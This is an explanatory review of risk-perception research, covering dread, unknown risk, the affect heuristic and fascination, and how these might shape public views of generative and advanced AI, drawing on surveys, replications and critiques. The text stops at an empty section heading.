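# How Dread and Fascination Shape Public Judgments of Advanced AI Risk

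## What do researchers mean by dread, unknown risk and fascination?

Risk perception research is the branch of psychology that studies how dangerous people think a hazard is, how much of that danger they will accept, and what they want governments to do about it. It took shape in the 1970s, when industrialists and regulators could not understand public opposition to nuclear power and other technologies. Two findings from its early decades still guide much of the work. People judge a hazard largely by how much dread it evokes and how unknown it seems, and their liking or disliking of a technology influences what they believe about both its risks and its benefits.

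Psychologists and pollsters now ask the public similar questions about advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed human ability across many tasks. People who warn about such systems usually have loss of human control or extinction in mind, and these seem like outcomes people would dread. But AI also makes people curious and excited, which the classic questionnaires did not measure. The terms for these reactions come from separate lines of research and are easy to confuse.

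### How lay people and experts ranked the same hazards

The field grew out of a disagreement between lay people and experts about risk. In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at Decision Research in Oregon, gave four groups of people the same list of 30 activities and technologies and asked them to score the risk of each. Three of the groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their spouses, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional group. The fourth was made up of experts. Raters gave the least risky item a 10 and scored everything else against it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Their paper *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* gives the full rankings. Some of the more telling ones are below, with 1 as the riskiest.

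| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Every group ranked cars near the top for risk. The groups disagreed about nuclear power, and the lay groups also differed among themselves.

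*Rating the Risks* (1979) compared the risk scores with the best technical estimates of yearly deaths, which were available for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores followed the deaths so closely (a correlation of .92) that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual fatalities. For the lay groups, the correlation was only .50 to .62.

Mistaken beliefs about death rates don't explain lay people's risk judgments very well. Slovic and colleagues report that lay people's estimates of yearly deaths were somewhat similar to the technical estimates, but their risk scores departed from their own estimates. They were also considering other things, including the potential for disaster. When the researchers asked how much deadlier a disastrous year would be than an average one, almost 40 percent of the answers for nuclear power implied more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and over a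 quarter implied 100,000 or more. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any given year. Still, most items on the list had little potential for disaster, so this could explain the risk scores for nuclear power but not much else.

### How a psychometric study works

The psychometric paradigm is a survey method in which people rate many hazards on set characteristics, and researchers use statistics to reduce those ratings to a few dimensions. Its model is "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", which Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published in 1978. They were responding to Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 had tried to infer acceptable risk from historical data on accidents and benefits. Starr concluded that the public will accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from voluntary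 activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit. Fischhoff's group doubted the assumptions behind this and asked people directly, recruiting 76 participants through the Oregon League of Women Voters. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 online repeat of the study, with nearly the same wording and 75 usable participants from across the United States, so readers can see which of the original findings lasted.

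The study uses a deliberately mixed list of 30 items, including alcoholic beverages, bicycles, handguns, food colouring, vaccinations, nuclear power and X-rays. Some participants score the items for risk and others score them for benefit. All participants then say whether each item's present risk is acceptable, too high, or could be higher, and by what factor it should change. According to the instructions, a rating of "too high" means that the risk calls for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice".

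Participants then rate every item on a seven-point scale for each of nine characteristics: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes immediately or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether skill or care can avert harm, whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

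The researchers then average all the raters' scores for each hazard on each scale, which gives a table of 30 rows and nine columns. In 2013, nuclear power averaged 5.28 for dread and 5.97 for catastrophe, while bicycles averaged 1.61 and 2.33. The rest of the analysis uses these averages to compare hazards with one another, so it leaves out differences between individual raters.

Many of the nine scales rise and fall together. Hazards that score high on "not known to those exposed", for instance, tend to score high on "not known to science" (a correlation of .85 in 2013). Because of this overlap, factor analysis can replace the original nine scales with a few new variables, called factors, with little loss of information. A loading, which runs from −1 to 1, shows how closely an original scale follows a factor. In 1978 two factors accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the average ratings,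 and in 2013 two factors accounted for 84 percent. The table below gives the loadings from both studies, which Fox-Glassman and Weber set out for comparison. Its first column shows what a rating of 7 meant.

| A rating of 7 means | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | .89 | .03 | .64 | .65 |
| Delayed | .70 | −.45 | .83 | −.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | .88 | −.39 | .98 | .03 |
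| Not known to science | .88 | −.28 | .85 | −.10 |
| Controllable | −.83 | −.24 | −.34 | −.88 |
| Old | −.87 | .14 | −.88 | −.31 |
| Catastrophic | .62 | .55 | −.18 | .85 |
| Dreaded | .67 | .60 | −.20 | .90 |
| Certain to be fatal | .11 | .91 | −.70 | .67 |

Finally, researchers score each hazard on both factors and plot it as a point, creating the "map" of hazards that textbooks reproduce.

The 1978 columns differ from the map shown in textbooks. Dread was associated slightly more with the first factor than with the second, which was mostly about whether a mishap would kill. Fischhoff's group called the two factors "technological risk" and "severity". Later studies with more hazards and more scales grouped control, catastrophe and dread together, and the 2013 replication looks more like those studies. The two dimensions are therefore broadly stable, but which characteristics belong to each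 depends somewhat on the hazards listed and on the raters.

### The two dimensions and the map

Slovic's 1987 review article in *Science*, *Perception of risk*, used the terms "dread risk" and "unknown risk", which researchers still use. Dread risk is the degree to which people judge a hazard to be uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, frightening, dangerous to future generations, and unfair in who bears the risk and who benefits. Unknown risk is the degree to which people judge a hazard to be new, unobservable, delayed in its effects, and poorly understood by those exposed or by science.

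Slovic and colleagues built a larger map from ratings on 18 characteristics. DNA technology, radioactive waste and nuclear reactors are high on both dread and unknown risk. Microwave ovens, water chlorination and antibiotics count as unknown but raise little dread. Nerve gas, large dams, coal mining and commercial aviation are dreaded but well understood. Bicycles, power mowers and recreational boats are low on both. These placings are from forty years ago, and placings can change. By 2013 nuclear power had dropped to tenth of 30 hazards on unknown risk, though people still dreaded it.

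Several studies have also found a third factor, the number of people exposed, according to the summary of the paradigm in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018). Researchers have disputed whether two dimensions are enough, including for AI.

The map interested governments because it was linked to public demand for regulation. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. These views were more closely related to dread risk than to unknown risk. Experts' judgments were much less closely related to a hazard's position on the map.

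That finding compares hazards. There is weaker evidence that the people who dread a technology most are also the keenest to regulate it. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed ratings from 95 lay people and calculated correlations both across hazards and across people. Across the 30 hazards, average dread correlated .68 with average perceived risk. Across people judging a single hazard, the correlation averaged .19, and even for nuclear power it was only .24. The correlation between perceived risk and the wish to see the risk reduced fell less, from .81 across hazards to .43 across people. Some of the drop is due to measurement, since averaging reduces the effect of careless answers and personal habits in using a scale, and if everyone gives nuclear power a 7 for dread, there is no variation to correlate with anything else. But most surveys about AI compare people answering about one technology,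 so the smaller correlations are the better benchmark for them.

Even across hazards, the link between perceived risk and wanting action may have weakened. In 1978, people tended to want the most safety improvement for the items they thought riskiest (correlations of .66 and .75 in the two halves of the sample). Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relation in 2013. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average considered that risk about acceptable. It's hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the sample was small and some of the 2013 averages are hard to believe, such as one implying that skiing should become seven to twelve times safer. Laws had also made many of the 30 items safer since 1978, so people could think an item dangerous and still feel that enough had been done.

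In the 2013 data, participants rated the more unknown hazards as less risky, and this effect was about as large as the effect of dread in the other direction. But all 30 items were old by then, and participants thought science understood nearly all of them well. The "unknown" hazards on the list were things like food colouring, so the result is weak evidence of how people treat a technology that really is new.

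The dimension matters more when something goes wrong. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents, among them a bus skidding on ice with 27 dead and a partial reactor meltdown with one dead. The women's worry about an accident, and the effort they thought society should put into preventing another, depended on what it revealed about the hazard. The number of dead made no difference to either. In a second study, 78 students judged how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning that similar or worse ones might follow. Their answers correlated .58 with the hazard's dread score, .71 with its unknown score, and .92 with the two combined. Slovic and colleagues had in mind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, which killed nobody at the time but changed the whole American nuclear industry. In their view, a small accident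 with a dreaded and poorly understood technology can have very large political effects.

Early critics of the paradigm included Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that it ignored the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it doesn't answer every question. They also conceded that the method is weakened by having the researcher choose the characteristics. When another team let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations, although people had shown concern for them whenever a questionnaire included the item.

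### Affect, and how it differs from dread, fear and worry

The field's second main idea concerns affect, a much fainter reaction. Affect is the quick sense that something is good or bad. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, point out how fast it arises when someone reads a word like "treasure" or "hate". The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people use this one feeling to judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology, instead of weighing each separately.

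This leads to three predictions. People who like a technology should think it both safe and useful, and people who dislike it should think it dangerous and useless, even though risky things are often very useful. News about benefits alone should change what people believe about risks. The pattern should also get stronger when people have no time to think, which Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested, among other things, in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*.

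The 30-hazard studies do not show the pattern. Average risk had no clear relation to average benefit in either 1978 or 2013. But different people rated risk and benefit, so one person's liking for an activity could not influence both scores. The pattern could have appeared in the averages only if most raters liked and disliked the same things. People may also differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. Slovic and colleagues mention a 1983 analysis by Tiemann and Tiemann that sorted respondents into four types. "Polarized" respondents saw high benefit and low risk together, much as the heuristic predicts. "Trade-off" respondents were willing to call an activity both risky and highly beneficial. Of the other two types, one focused mainly on benefits and the other mainly on risks.

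Dread, in the psychometric sense, is a property that people ascribe to a hazard. Respondents judge whether "people" have learned to live with a risk or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction". They are not asked how they feel themselves, so a nervous flyer who knows that most passengers board calmly may give aviation a low dread rating. The dread dimension is an even less direct measure of feeling, because it also includes judgments about control, fatality and the number of people who would die together.

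Fear is an emotion that a particular person feels at a particular time. Researchers study it by asking people how afraid they feel or by making them afraid. A person can call nerve gas dreadful without feeling afraid.

When newspapers report that people are worried about something, they are usually citing a poll that asked how concerned respondents were. The answers may reflect some fear, but they may equally reflect a calm estimate that harm is likely or a view that the matter deserves attention. A poll in which most people say they are worried about a technology therefore doesn't establish that they are frightened of it or how it rates on dread.

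### Fascination

Fascination has no standard scale of this kind. The nine characteristics do not include it, and the closest item in the 1978 procedure was an instruction to count people's enjoyment as a benefit of an activity. Here the word covers curiosity, excitement and awe about a technology. These are different responses, so a study that measures one may tell us little about the others.

Curiosity is the wish to find out more. People can be curious about something they like, dislike, or have no opinion on yet. Excitement is lively, pleasant anticipation, and of the three it is the one pollsters usually ask about. It also fits most easily into the affect heuristic, since people who are excited about something normally think it is good.

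Awe is harder to classify. In a 2003 paper, Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt described it as the response to something vast that a person cannot fit into their existing understanding of the world. They treated threat as one of the things that can change how awe feels, so the emotion covers both wonder at a night sky and the feeling of standing too close to a thunderstorm. Someone in awe of a very capable machine could be delighted, alarmed, or both at once.

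People who feel both strong dread and strong fascination are ambivalent. Indifferent people feel little of either, but both groups will choose the middle of a single scale from "bad" to "good", so researchers have to ask about positive and negative feelings separately to distinguish them. It is not obvious what the affect heuristic predicts for ambivalent people, because it describes judgments based on one overall feeling and they have two that conflict.

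### Two statistical terms

Studies of how such feelings relate to policy views usually report a standardised coefficient, β. This is the change in an outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation change in a predictor when the other predictors are held fixed. The change in the outcome is also given in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are. If β for fear is 0.30 in a study of support for regulation, people one standard deviation more fearful than otherwise similar people score, on average, 0.30 standard deviations higher on support.

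Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. For example, fear might be linked to strong support for regulation among curious people but make hardly any difference among incurious people.

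## Where does AI fall on the map of dread and unknown risk?

AI was not among the 30 hazards that people rated in 1978 and again in 2013. More recently, Italian psychologists compared generative AI, which writes text and makes images, with six other digital threats. Researchers in Basel included "artificial intelligence" in a list of 1,004 risks, but their article gives no separate score for it. No study found so far has asked people to rate advanced AI, or the loss of human control over it, on the psychometric scales, so advanced AI's place on the map has to be inferred.

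### Generative AI among seven digital threats

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025. All used digital tools at work, about half worked in the IT sector, and 70 percent were men. Laus Informatica, an Italian company, paid for the research and employs one of the researchers.

Participants read a short description of each threat and rated how risky it was from 1 to 7. They then rated it on nine seven-point scales, most similar to those in the 1978 study. Five scales made up the dread score: whether the harm is controllable, whether few or many people are exposed, whether the risk is common or terrifying, whether the consequences are fatal, and whether people take the risk voluntarily. Four made up the unknown score: whether the effects are immediate or delayed, whether the risk is new, whether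 workers know about it, and whether experts know about it. The description of generative AI gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DALL·E as examples, so participants had everyday products in mind rather than a future system that might escape control.

The table lists the averages for each threat, from most to least risky. The last two columns show how closely participants' risk ratings for a threat followed their own dread and unknown scores for it.

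| Threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown | Correlation of risk with dread | Correlation of risk with unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | .30 | −.14 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | .40 | −.07 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | .32 | −.17 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | .44 | −.10 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | .26 | −.04 |
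| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | .47 | −.05 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | .42 | .12 |

Participants rated generative AI as the most unknown threat, almost a full point above the next one, and it was the only threat to score above the middle of the scale. Carbone and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups according to their answers, and AI had the highest unknown score in every group, including the one that claimed the most cybersecurity expertise. The groups overlap a great deal (a standard measure of how cleanly they separate came to 0.10, where 1 would be perfect), so their labels, such as "Vigilant Realists", don't deserve much weight. But the finding about AI doesn't depend on how participants are grouped.

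Generative AI ranked fourth of seven threats on dread. Carbone and colleagues put it in the "high-dread and high-unknown quadrant" of their map, which is correct only in that its dread score of 4.39 is a little above the scale's midpoint of 4. Every threat except browsing scored between 4.25 and 4.73. Nothing on the list resembles nerve gas or a nuclear reactor, so we can use the study to compare AI with phishing but not with the hazards on Slovic's map. The dread score also includes a question about how many people are exposed, in place of the older one about whether a hazard kills people one at a time or many at once. A popular product could score high on exposure without frightening anyone.

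Generative AI received the second-lowest overall risk rating, more than two points below malware. One likely reason is that most of the other items on the list are crimes, such as phishing, that nobody chooses to experience, whereas people open a chatbot or a web browser because they want something from it. Participants also disagreed about AI more than about any other threat. The standard deviation of their risk ratings was 1.55 for AI, compared with 0.84 for malware.

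### Does unfamiliarity alarm people?

The Italian results give little support to the common explanation that people worry about AI because it is new and they don't understand it. Participants who found generative AI more dreadful also thought it riskier (r = .47, the strongest such correlation of the seven), but how unknown they found it was almost unrelated to how risky they thought it was (r = −.05). With 300 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between roughly −.16 and .06, so any link among workers like these is weak at most.

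The pattern is similar across the seven threats' averages in the table, where risk correlates about .75 with dread and −.56 with unknown. Seven data points are very few, and the correlation with unknown weakens to about −.27 without generative AI, but nothing in these averages suggests that people find the less familiar threats riskier. The 2013 repeat of the 30-hazard study had similar results.

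Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics, a long-standing critic of the psychometric paradigm, had reached this conclusion about novelty well before generative AI. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argued that the newness of a risk has little effect on how risky people think it is. He also thought that dread explained little and that researchers had measured it badly. The correlation of .47 fits his view of dread less well, though it is somewhat circular, since a person who has just rated a threat as not risky at all is unlikely to then call it terrifying, fatal and uncontrollable.

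Carbone and colleagues treat AI's unfamiliarity as a source of public concern and recommend communication that makes AI more familiar. Their correlations suggest that such communication would do little to change how risky people think AI is, but it might have other benefits, such as helping people use the tools properly.

Unknown scores varied about as much for AI as for the other threats, so a lack of disagreement doesn't explain the correlation of zero. But the score combines four questions whose effects may cancel out. Someone who believes that even experts don't understand AI might be alarmed, while someone who believes its effects lie far in the future might be relaxed, and the two would get similar unknown scores. The researchers do not report results for the four questions separately. Unfamiliarity could also matter mostly after something goes wrong, as in Slovic's accident studies.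 So the evidence counts against the claim that novelty alone is enough to alarm people, but novelty may still make them quicker to react to bad news.

### A list of 1,004 risks

"Unknown" does so little to predict perceived risk that it may not be a real dimension. The best data on this come from Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. They wanted a list of hazards that did not depend on a few researchers' choices. They started with 10,351 nouns and verbs, then used human votes and computer comparisons of meaning to select 1,004 that people could plausibly see as risks. They call the ratings of these words the Basel Risk Norms.

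In one group, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 items were, on a scale from −100 to 100. In a second group, 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine characteristics from the 1978 study. Each item received about 150 riskiness ratings and 47 sets of characteristic ratings. The team finished collecting data on October 10, 2022, shortly before the public launch of ChatGPT.

Hussain and colleagues then reduced the nine characteristics to a few components, much as earlier researchers had done with factor analysis. Two components accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation, close to the figures from 1978 and 2013, but the first accounted for nearly all of this. That component captured dread and fatality and correlated .82 with average riskiness. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it was not the familiar "unknown" dimension. Ratings of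 how new a risk was, and how well known it was to the people exposed, were related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second.

Across a wide range of risks, there seems to be one strong dimension, which looks a lot like dread, and several weak ones. Hussain and colleagues conclude that dividing risk perception into dread and unknown risk may be too simple. The choice of items may partly explain this result. The 30 original hazards included many technologies, for which it makes sense to ask how well the risks are known to science. That question may distinguish less sharply among a thousand everyday words.

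Other research suggests that the structure depends on the hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) uses three survey datasets on Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each. Catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together every time, and so did "unknown to the public" and "unknown to scientists". But for two of the four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. If the same happened with AI, the questions most relevant to losing control of it would fall outside the dread dimension.

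The Basel article mentions artificial intelligence, vaccination and nuclear energy among the 1,004 items but prints no ratings for them. The researchers have made the ratings public in data files, so AI could be compared directly with nuclear energy. The comparison would describe opinion in the autumn of 2022, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

### Why averaging makes the map look more powerful

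The nine characteristics predicted 81.8 percent of the variance in riskiness in the Basel data, even for items that Hussain and colleagues had held back when fitting the model. This figure refers to differences among 1,004 averages, so it does not show how well dread and related characteristics predict an individual's judgments of risk.

To see why, suppose that differences among hazards make up 30 percent of the variance in individual ratings, and differences among raters and careless answers make up the other 70 percent. A model that captures 82 percent of the differences among hazards then explains about 25 percent of the variance in individual ratings (0.82 × 0.30). Averaging 150 people's ratings of each hazard mostly cancels out the differences among raters and the careless answers, provided they are independent from one person to the next. Their contribution to the variance falls from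 0.70 to about 0.005 (0.70/150). The model now explains 0.246 of the remaining 0.305, or 81 percent, although neither the model nor anyone's individual ratings have changed.

Sjöberg made this objection in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches to Risk Perception* (1996). He put the model's real explanatory power at about 20 percent and called its apparent success a "statistical illusion". For each of 36 hazards, he used nine characteristics to predict which people would think it riskier. The characteristics explained 22 percent of the variance on average, and at most 43 percent. In 1989, Gardner and Gould found an average of 29 percent for six hazards, with a low of 14 percent for nuclear weapons in one of the two American states they surveyed.

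Sjöberg also proposed adding "unnatural risk" to the model in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000). In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he named "tampering with nature" as an important influence on whether people accept a technology. Neither AI study asked about this, though it could well matter for machines that imitate human thought and creativity.

Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005) were more conciliatory in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*. They had respondents to a Swiss mail survey judge 26 hazards on nine characteristics, and analysed the answers with a method that preserves differences between respondents. People differed in how they perceived the hazards, and these differences were related to traits such as general trust. The researchers recommended using such methods more often, alongside the traditional ones.

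Defenders of the paradigm replied that the critics had changed two things at once. Willis, DeKay and colleagues pointed out in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (2005) that studies like Sjöberg's stopped averaging people's ratings and also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. A model built to compare hazards may do badly at comparing people, whether or not the ratings are averaged.

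To separate the two effects, researchers can still compare hazards but analyse each person's ratings individually. Kraus and Slovic did this in 1988 with 96 people, who judged 32 unnamed hazards from descriptions of seven characteristics. The characteristics explained a median of 94 percent of the variance in riskiness for the averages and 69 percent for individuals, whose figures ranged from 27 to 98 percent. These figures are high partly because participants had little else to go on. But when Willis and colleagues had 30 people rate 34 real environmental hazards, they too found that explanatory power fell much less from averages to individuals than the critics' figures would suggest.

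*Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) repeated the analysis in Santiago, Chile, with more conventional hazards. Averaging did inflate the results, and analyzing differences among people instead of among hazards lowered them by a similar amount. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), reported that the classic factors explain differences among individuals better than earlier work had implied. Sjöberg was therefore right that the large percentages exaggerate the model's power, but his 20 percent is not a fair measure of how well it explains differences among hazards, which was its original purpose.

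The table collects the main figures. The last row is the square of the Italian correlation of .47, which gives the share of variance that the dread score explains by itself.

| Comparison | Study | Variance in perceived risk explained |
|---|---|---|
| Among hazards, using averages | Kraus and Slovic | 94% (median) |
| Among hazards, using averages | Hussain and colleagues | 82% |
| Among hazards, one person at a time | Kraus and Slovic | 69% (median) |
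| Among people, one hazard at a time | Gardner and Gould | 29% (mean) |
| Among people, one hazard at a time | Sjöberg | 22% (mean) |
| Among people, generative AI only | Carbone and colleagues | 22% (dread score alone) |

The Italian figure for AI is typical of studies that compare people. Dread therefore predicts moderately well which individuals think generative AI is risky, but most of the disagreement has other causes. AI's position on a map of average ratings is a better guide to how the public as a whole ranks it against other hazards.

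### Using high stakes as a substitute for dread

In an older study, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) proposed that American conservatives are warier of AI than liberals because they are more sensitive to risk, and that this sensitivity matters most when a task has serious consequences. They treated the seriousness of the consequences as a parallel to dread but did not measure dread itself.

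First, 400 people rated how risky it would be to rely on AI and how comfortable they would feel doing so. More conservative participants saw more risk in AI that diagnoses disease (β = .14) and in driverless cars (β = .22), and these risk judgments statistically accounted for their lower comfort. For AI "in general", the link between conservatism and perceived risk was too weak to distinguish from chance.

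In the next study, 221 people rated how consequential 27 tasks were on a scale from −50 to 50. Diagnosing disease scored 39, driving a car 26, and evaluating jokes −24. A separate group of 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with each task. More conservative participants trusted AI very slightly less with the consequential tasks (β = −.04), but not with the others. In a third study, 502 people judged either AI that drives cars or AI that recommends music. Participants rated the cars as much riskier (64 versus 21 on a 100-point scale), and more conservative participants saw more risk in the cars (β = .27) but not in the music recommendations.

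These results show that, at least before chatbots, political differences over AI depended on what the AI was for, but they show much less about dread. Castelo and Ward called a task consequential if it was important and doing it well had serious consequences. Surgery is highly consequential by that definition, yet patients choose it, it affects one person at a time, and doctors understand it well. A dreaded hazard in the psychometric sense differs in all three ways. If high stakes worked like dread, we would also expect people to trust AI less with consequential tasks overall, but Castelo and Ward found no such effect.

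The study was also limited to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. The introduction to the first study warned participants that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and start to hurt people. But the questions that followed were about medicine, cars and AI in general, so we can't tell from the answers what participants thought of that warning.

### Where would loss of control fall?

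Surveys about future AI usually don't measure dread or unknown risk. Even *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on the psychometric model, has people rate likelihood, risk, benefit and value instead. The ratings below are therefore inferences about how an ordinary respondent would probably use the nine characteristics from 1978 to rate the scenario that worries many AI researchers, in which humans lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

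| Characteristic | Likely rating | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | High | People who never use AI would be exposed too. |
| Uncontrollable | Very high | The scenario consists of losing control. |
| Catastrophic | Very high | The harm would reach many people at once. |
| Certain to be fatal | Depends on the wording | Extinction is fatal by definition, but people might survive under AI control. |
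| Dreaded | Uncertain | The scenario is frightening, but it may seem too remote to cause a gut reaction. |
| Not known to those exposed | High | Italian workers already find today's generative AI unfamiliar. |
| Not known to science | High | Nobody has observed such an event, so scientists have no past cases to study. |
| New | Fairly high | The technology is recent, although films have told the story for decades. |
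| Delayed | Uncertain | A takeover could be sudden or very gradual. |

Slovic's later list also includes harm to future generations and an unfair division of risks and benefits, and respondents would probably rate loss of control high on both. These guesses put it in the same corner of the 1980s map as nuclear reactors and radioactive waste, high on both dread and unknown risk. It would almost certainly score higher on dread than generative AI did in Italy, because most of the dread questions fit it far better than a chatbot.

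Dread itself, the rating that gave the dimension its name, is the least certain, because a disaster can be enormous without causing much of a gut reaction. In 2023 polling that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes, about 17 percent of respondents picked AI or robots as a likely cause of human extinction, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war and 38 percent for climate change. The University of Zurich reported in 2025 that people generally worry more about AI's immediate harms, such as lost jobs, than about a future in which it threatens humanity. These findings are about likelihood and concern, which differ from dread, since people may dread nuclear war while thinking it improbable. Opinion about AI may also have changed since 2023. Still, given these findings, it would be unwise to assume that people strongly dread AI just because the scenarios are extreme.

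In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest some reasons why extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people for long: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect the warnings with their own lives. If this is right, respondents might rate loss of control as catastrophic and fatal but say that people can think about it calmly. That would be unusual, since ratings of catastrophe, fatality and dread are normally correlated, and averaging the three would hide the difference.

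The wording of any such study can also distort its results. If researchers describe the hazard as "losing control of AI", a high score for "uncontrollable" only repeats the description. If they write only "advanced AI", many people will think of a better chatbot. A fairer test would describe what the systems could do without saying what might go wrong, and ask respondents to rate them alongside nuclear power, pandemics and gene editing. A high score for "uncontrollable" would then reflect the respondents' own opinions.

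## Do people who see more benefit in AI also see less risk?

The affect heuristic predicts that people who like AI will think it both safer and more useful, so testing it requires ratings of AI's benefits as well as its risks. Surveys find that people who see more benefit in AI tend to see less risk, but the strength of the link depends heavily on how researchers ask. This section begins with the main experiments on the heuristic, which are about older technologies.

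### Experiments on the affect heuristic

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people tended to see less benefit in activities and technologies they judged riskier. The pattern held on two measures and depended on how favourably a person viewed the activity overall. This fits the affect heuristic, but the same correlation could arise without any feeling involved if people, when asked how risky something is, subtract its benefits and report a "net" risk.

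Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling played a part. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. If people use the heuristic, the negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings should be stronger among the hurried students.

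The researchers calculated the correlation in three ways. The first two rows of the table leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings would have dominated the result.

| Correlation between risk and benefit | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Across activities, using group averages | −.69 | −.62 |
| Across activities, within each student's own ratings (mean) | −.45 | −.33 |
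| Across students, one activity at a time (mean) | −.37 | −.12 |

The last row is the closest to a survey about AI. It shows, for example, whether students who thought alcohol unusually risky also thought it unusually low in benefit. Students under time pressure did (r = −.71), but those without it did not (r = .07). The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. For nuclear power, the correlation was −.07 without time pressure and −.30 with it, a difference that could be chance in groups this small.

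Time pressure cut the average time students took to rate a risk only from about 5.5 seconds to 4.4, so it's a little surprising that it had so much effect. Among students who weren't rushed, views of an activity's risk were only weakly related to views of its benefit, so we shouldn't expect every survey to find the inverse relationship.

In the second experiment, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a paragraph about each technology and rated it again. Each group's paragraphs described either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit, and left out the other attribute. One paragraph described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal regulators stationed at every plant. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's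 risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph hadn't mentioned benefits.

Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The paragraphs changed the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the heuristic predicts in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent.

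*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. Across the 12 combinations of technology and paragraph, changes in risk and benefit ratings correlated at −.87 in the American sample and −.84 in the British one, compared with −.75 in the original experiment. Because these correlations are based on 12 group results, they greatly overstate how predictable any one person is. The average changes in ratings better indicate the size of the effect.

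| What people read | Average change in the rating of the other attribute |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 points |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 points |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 points |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 points |

The heuristic predicts that the last group would see more risk. They didn't, even though the paragraphs had convinced them that the benefits were low. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about low benefits may not cause much emotion. People may also know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, since nobody has a reason to tolerate danger from something useless. If the same pattern holds for AI, warnings about its dangers would make it seem less useful, but convincing people that it is useless would not necessarily make them more afraid of it.

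### Ratings of 71 possible futures

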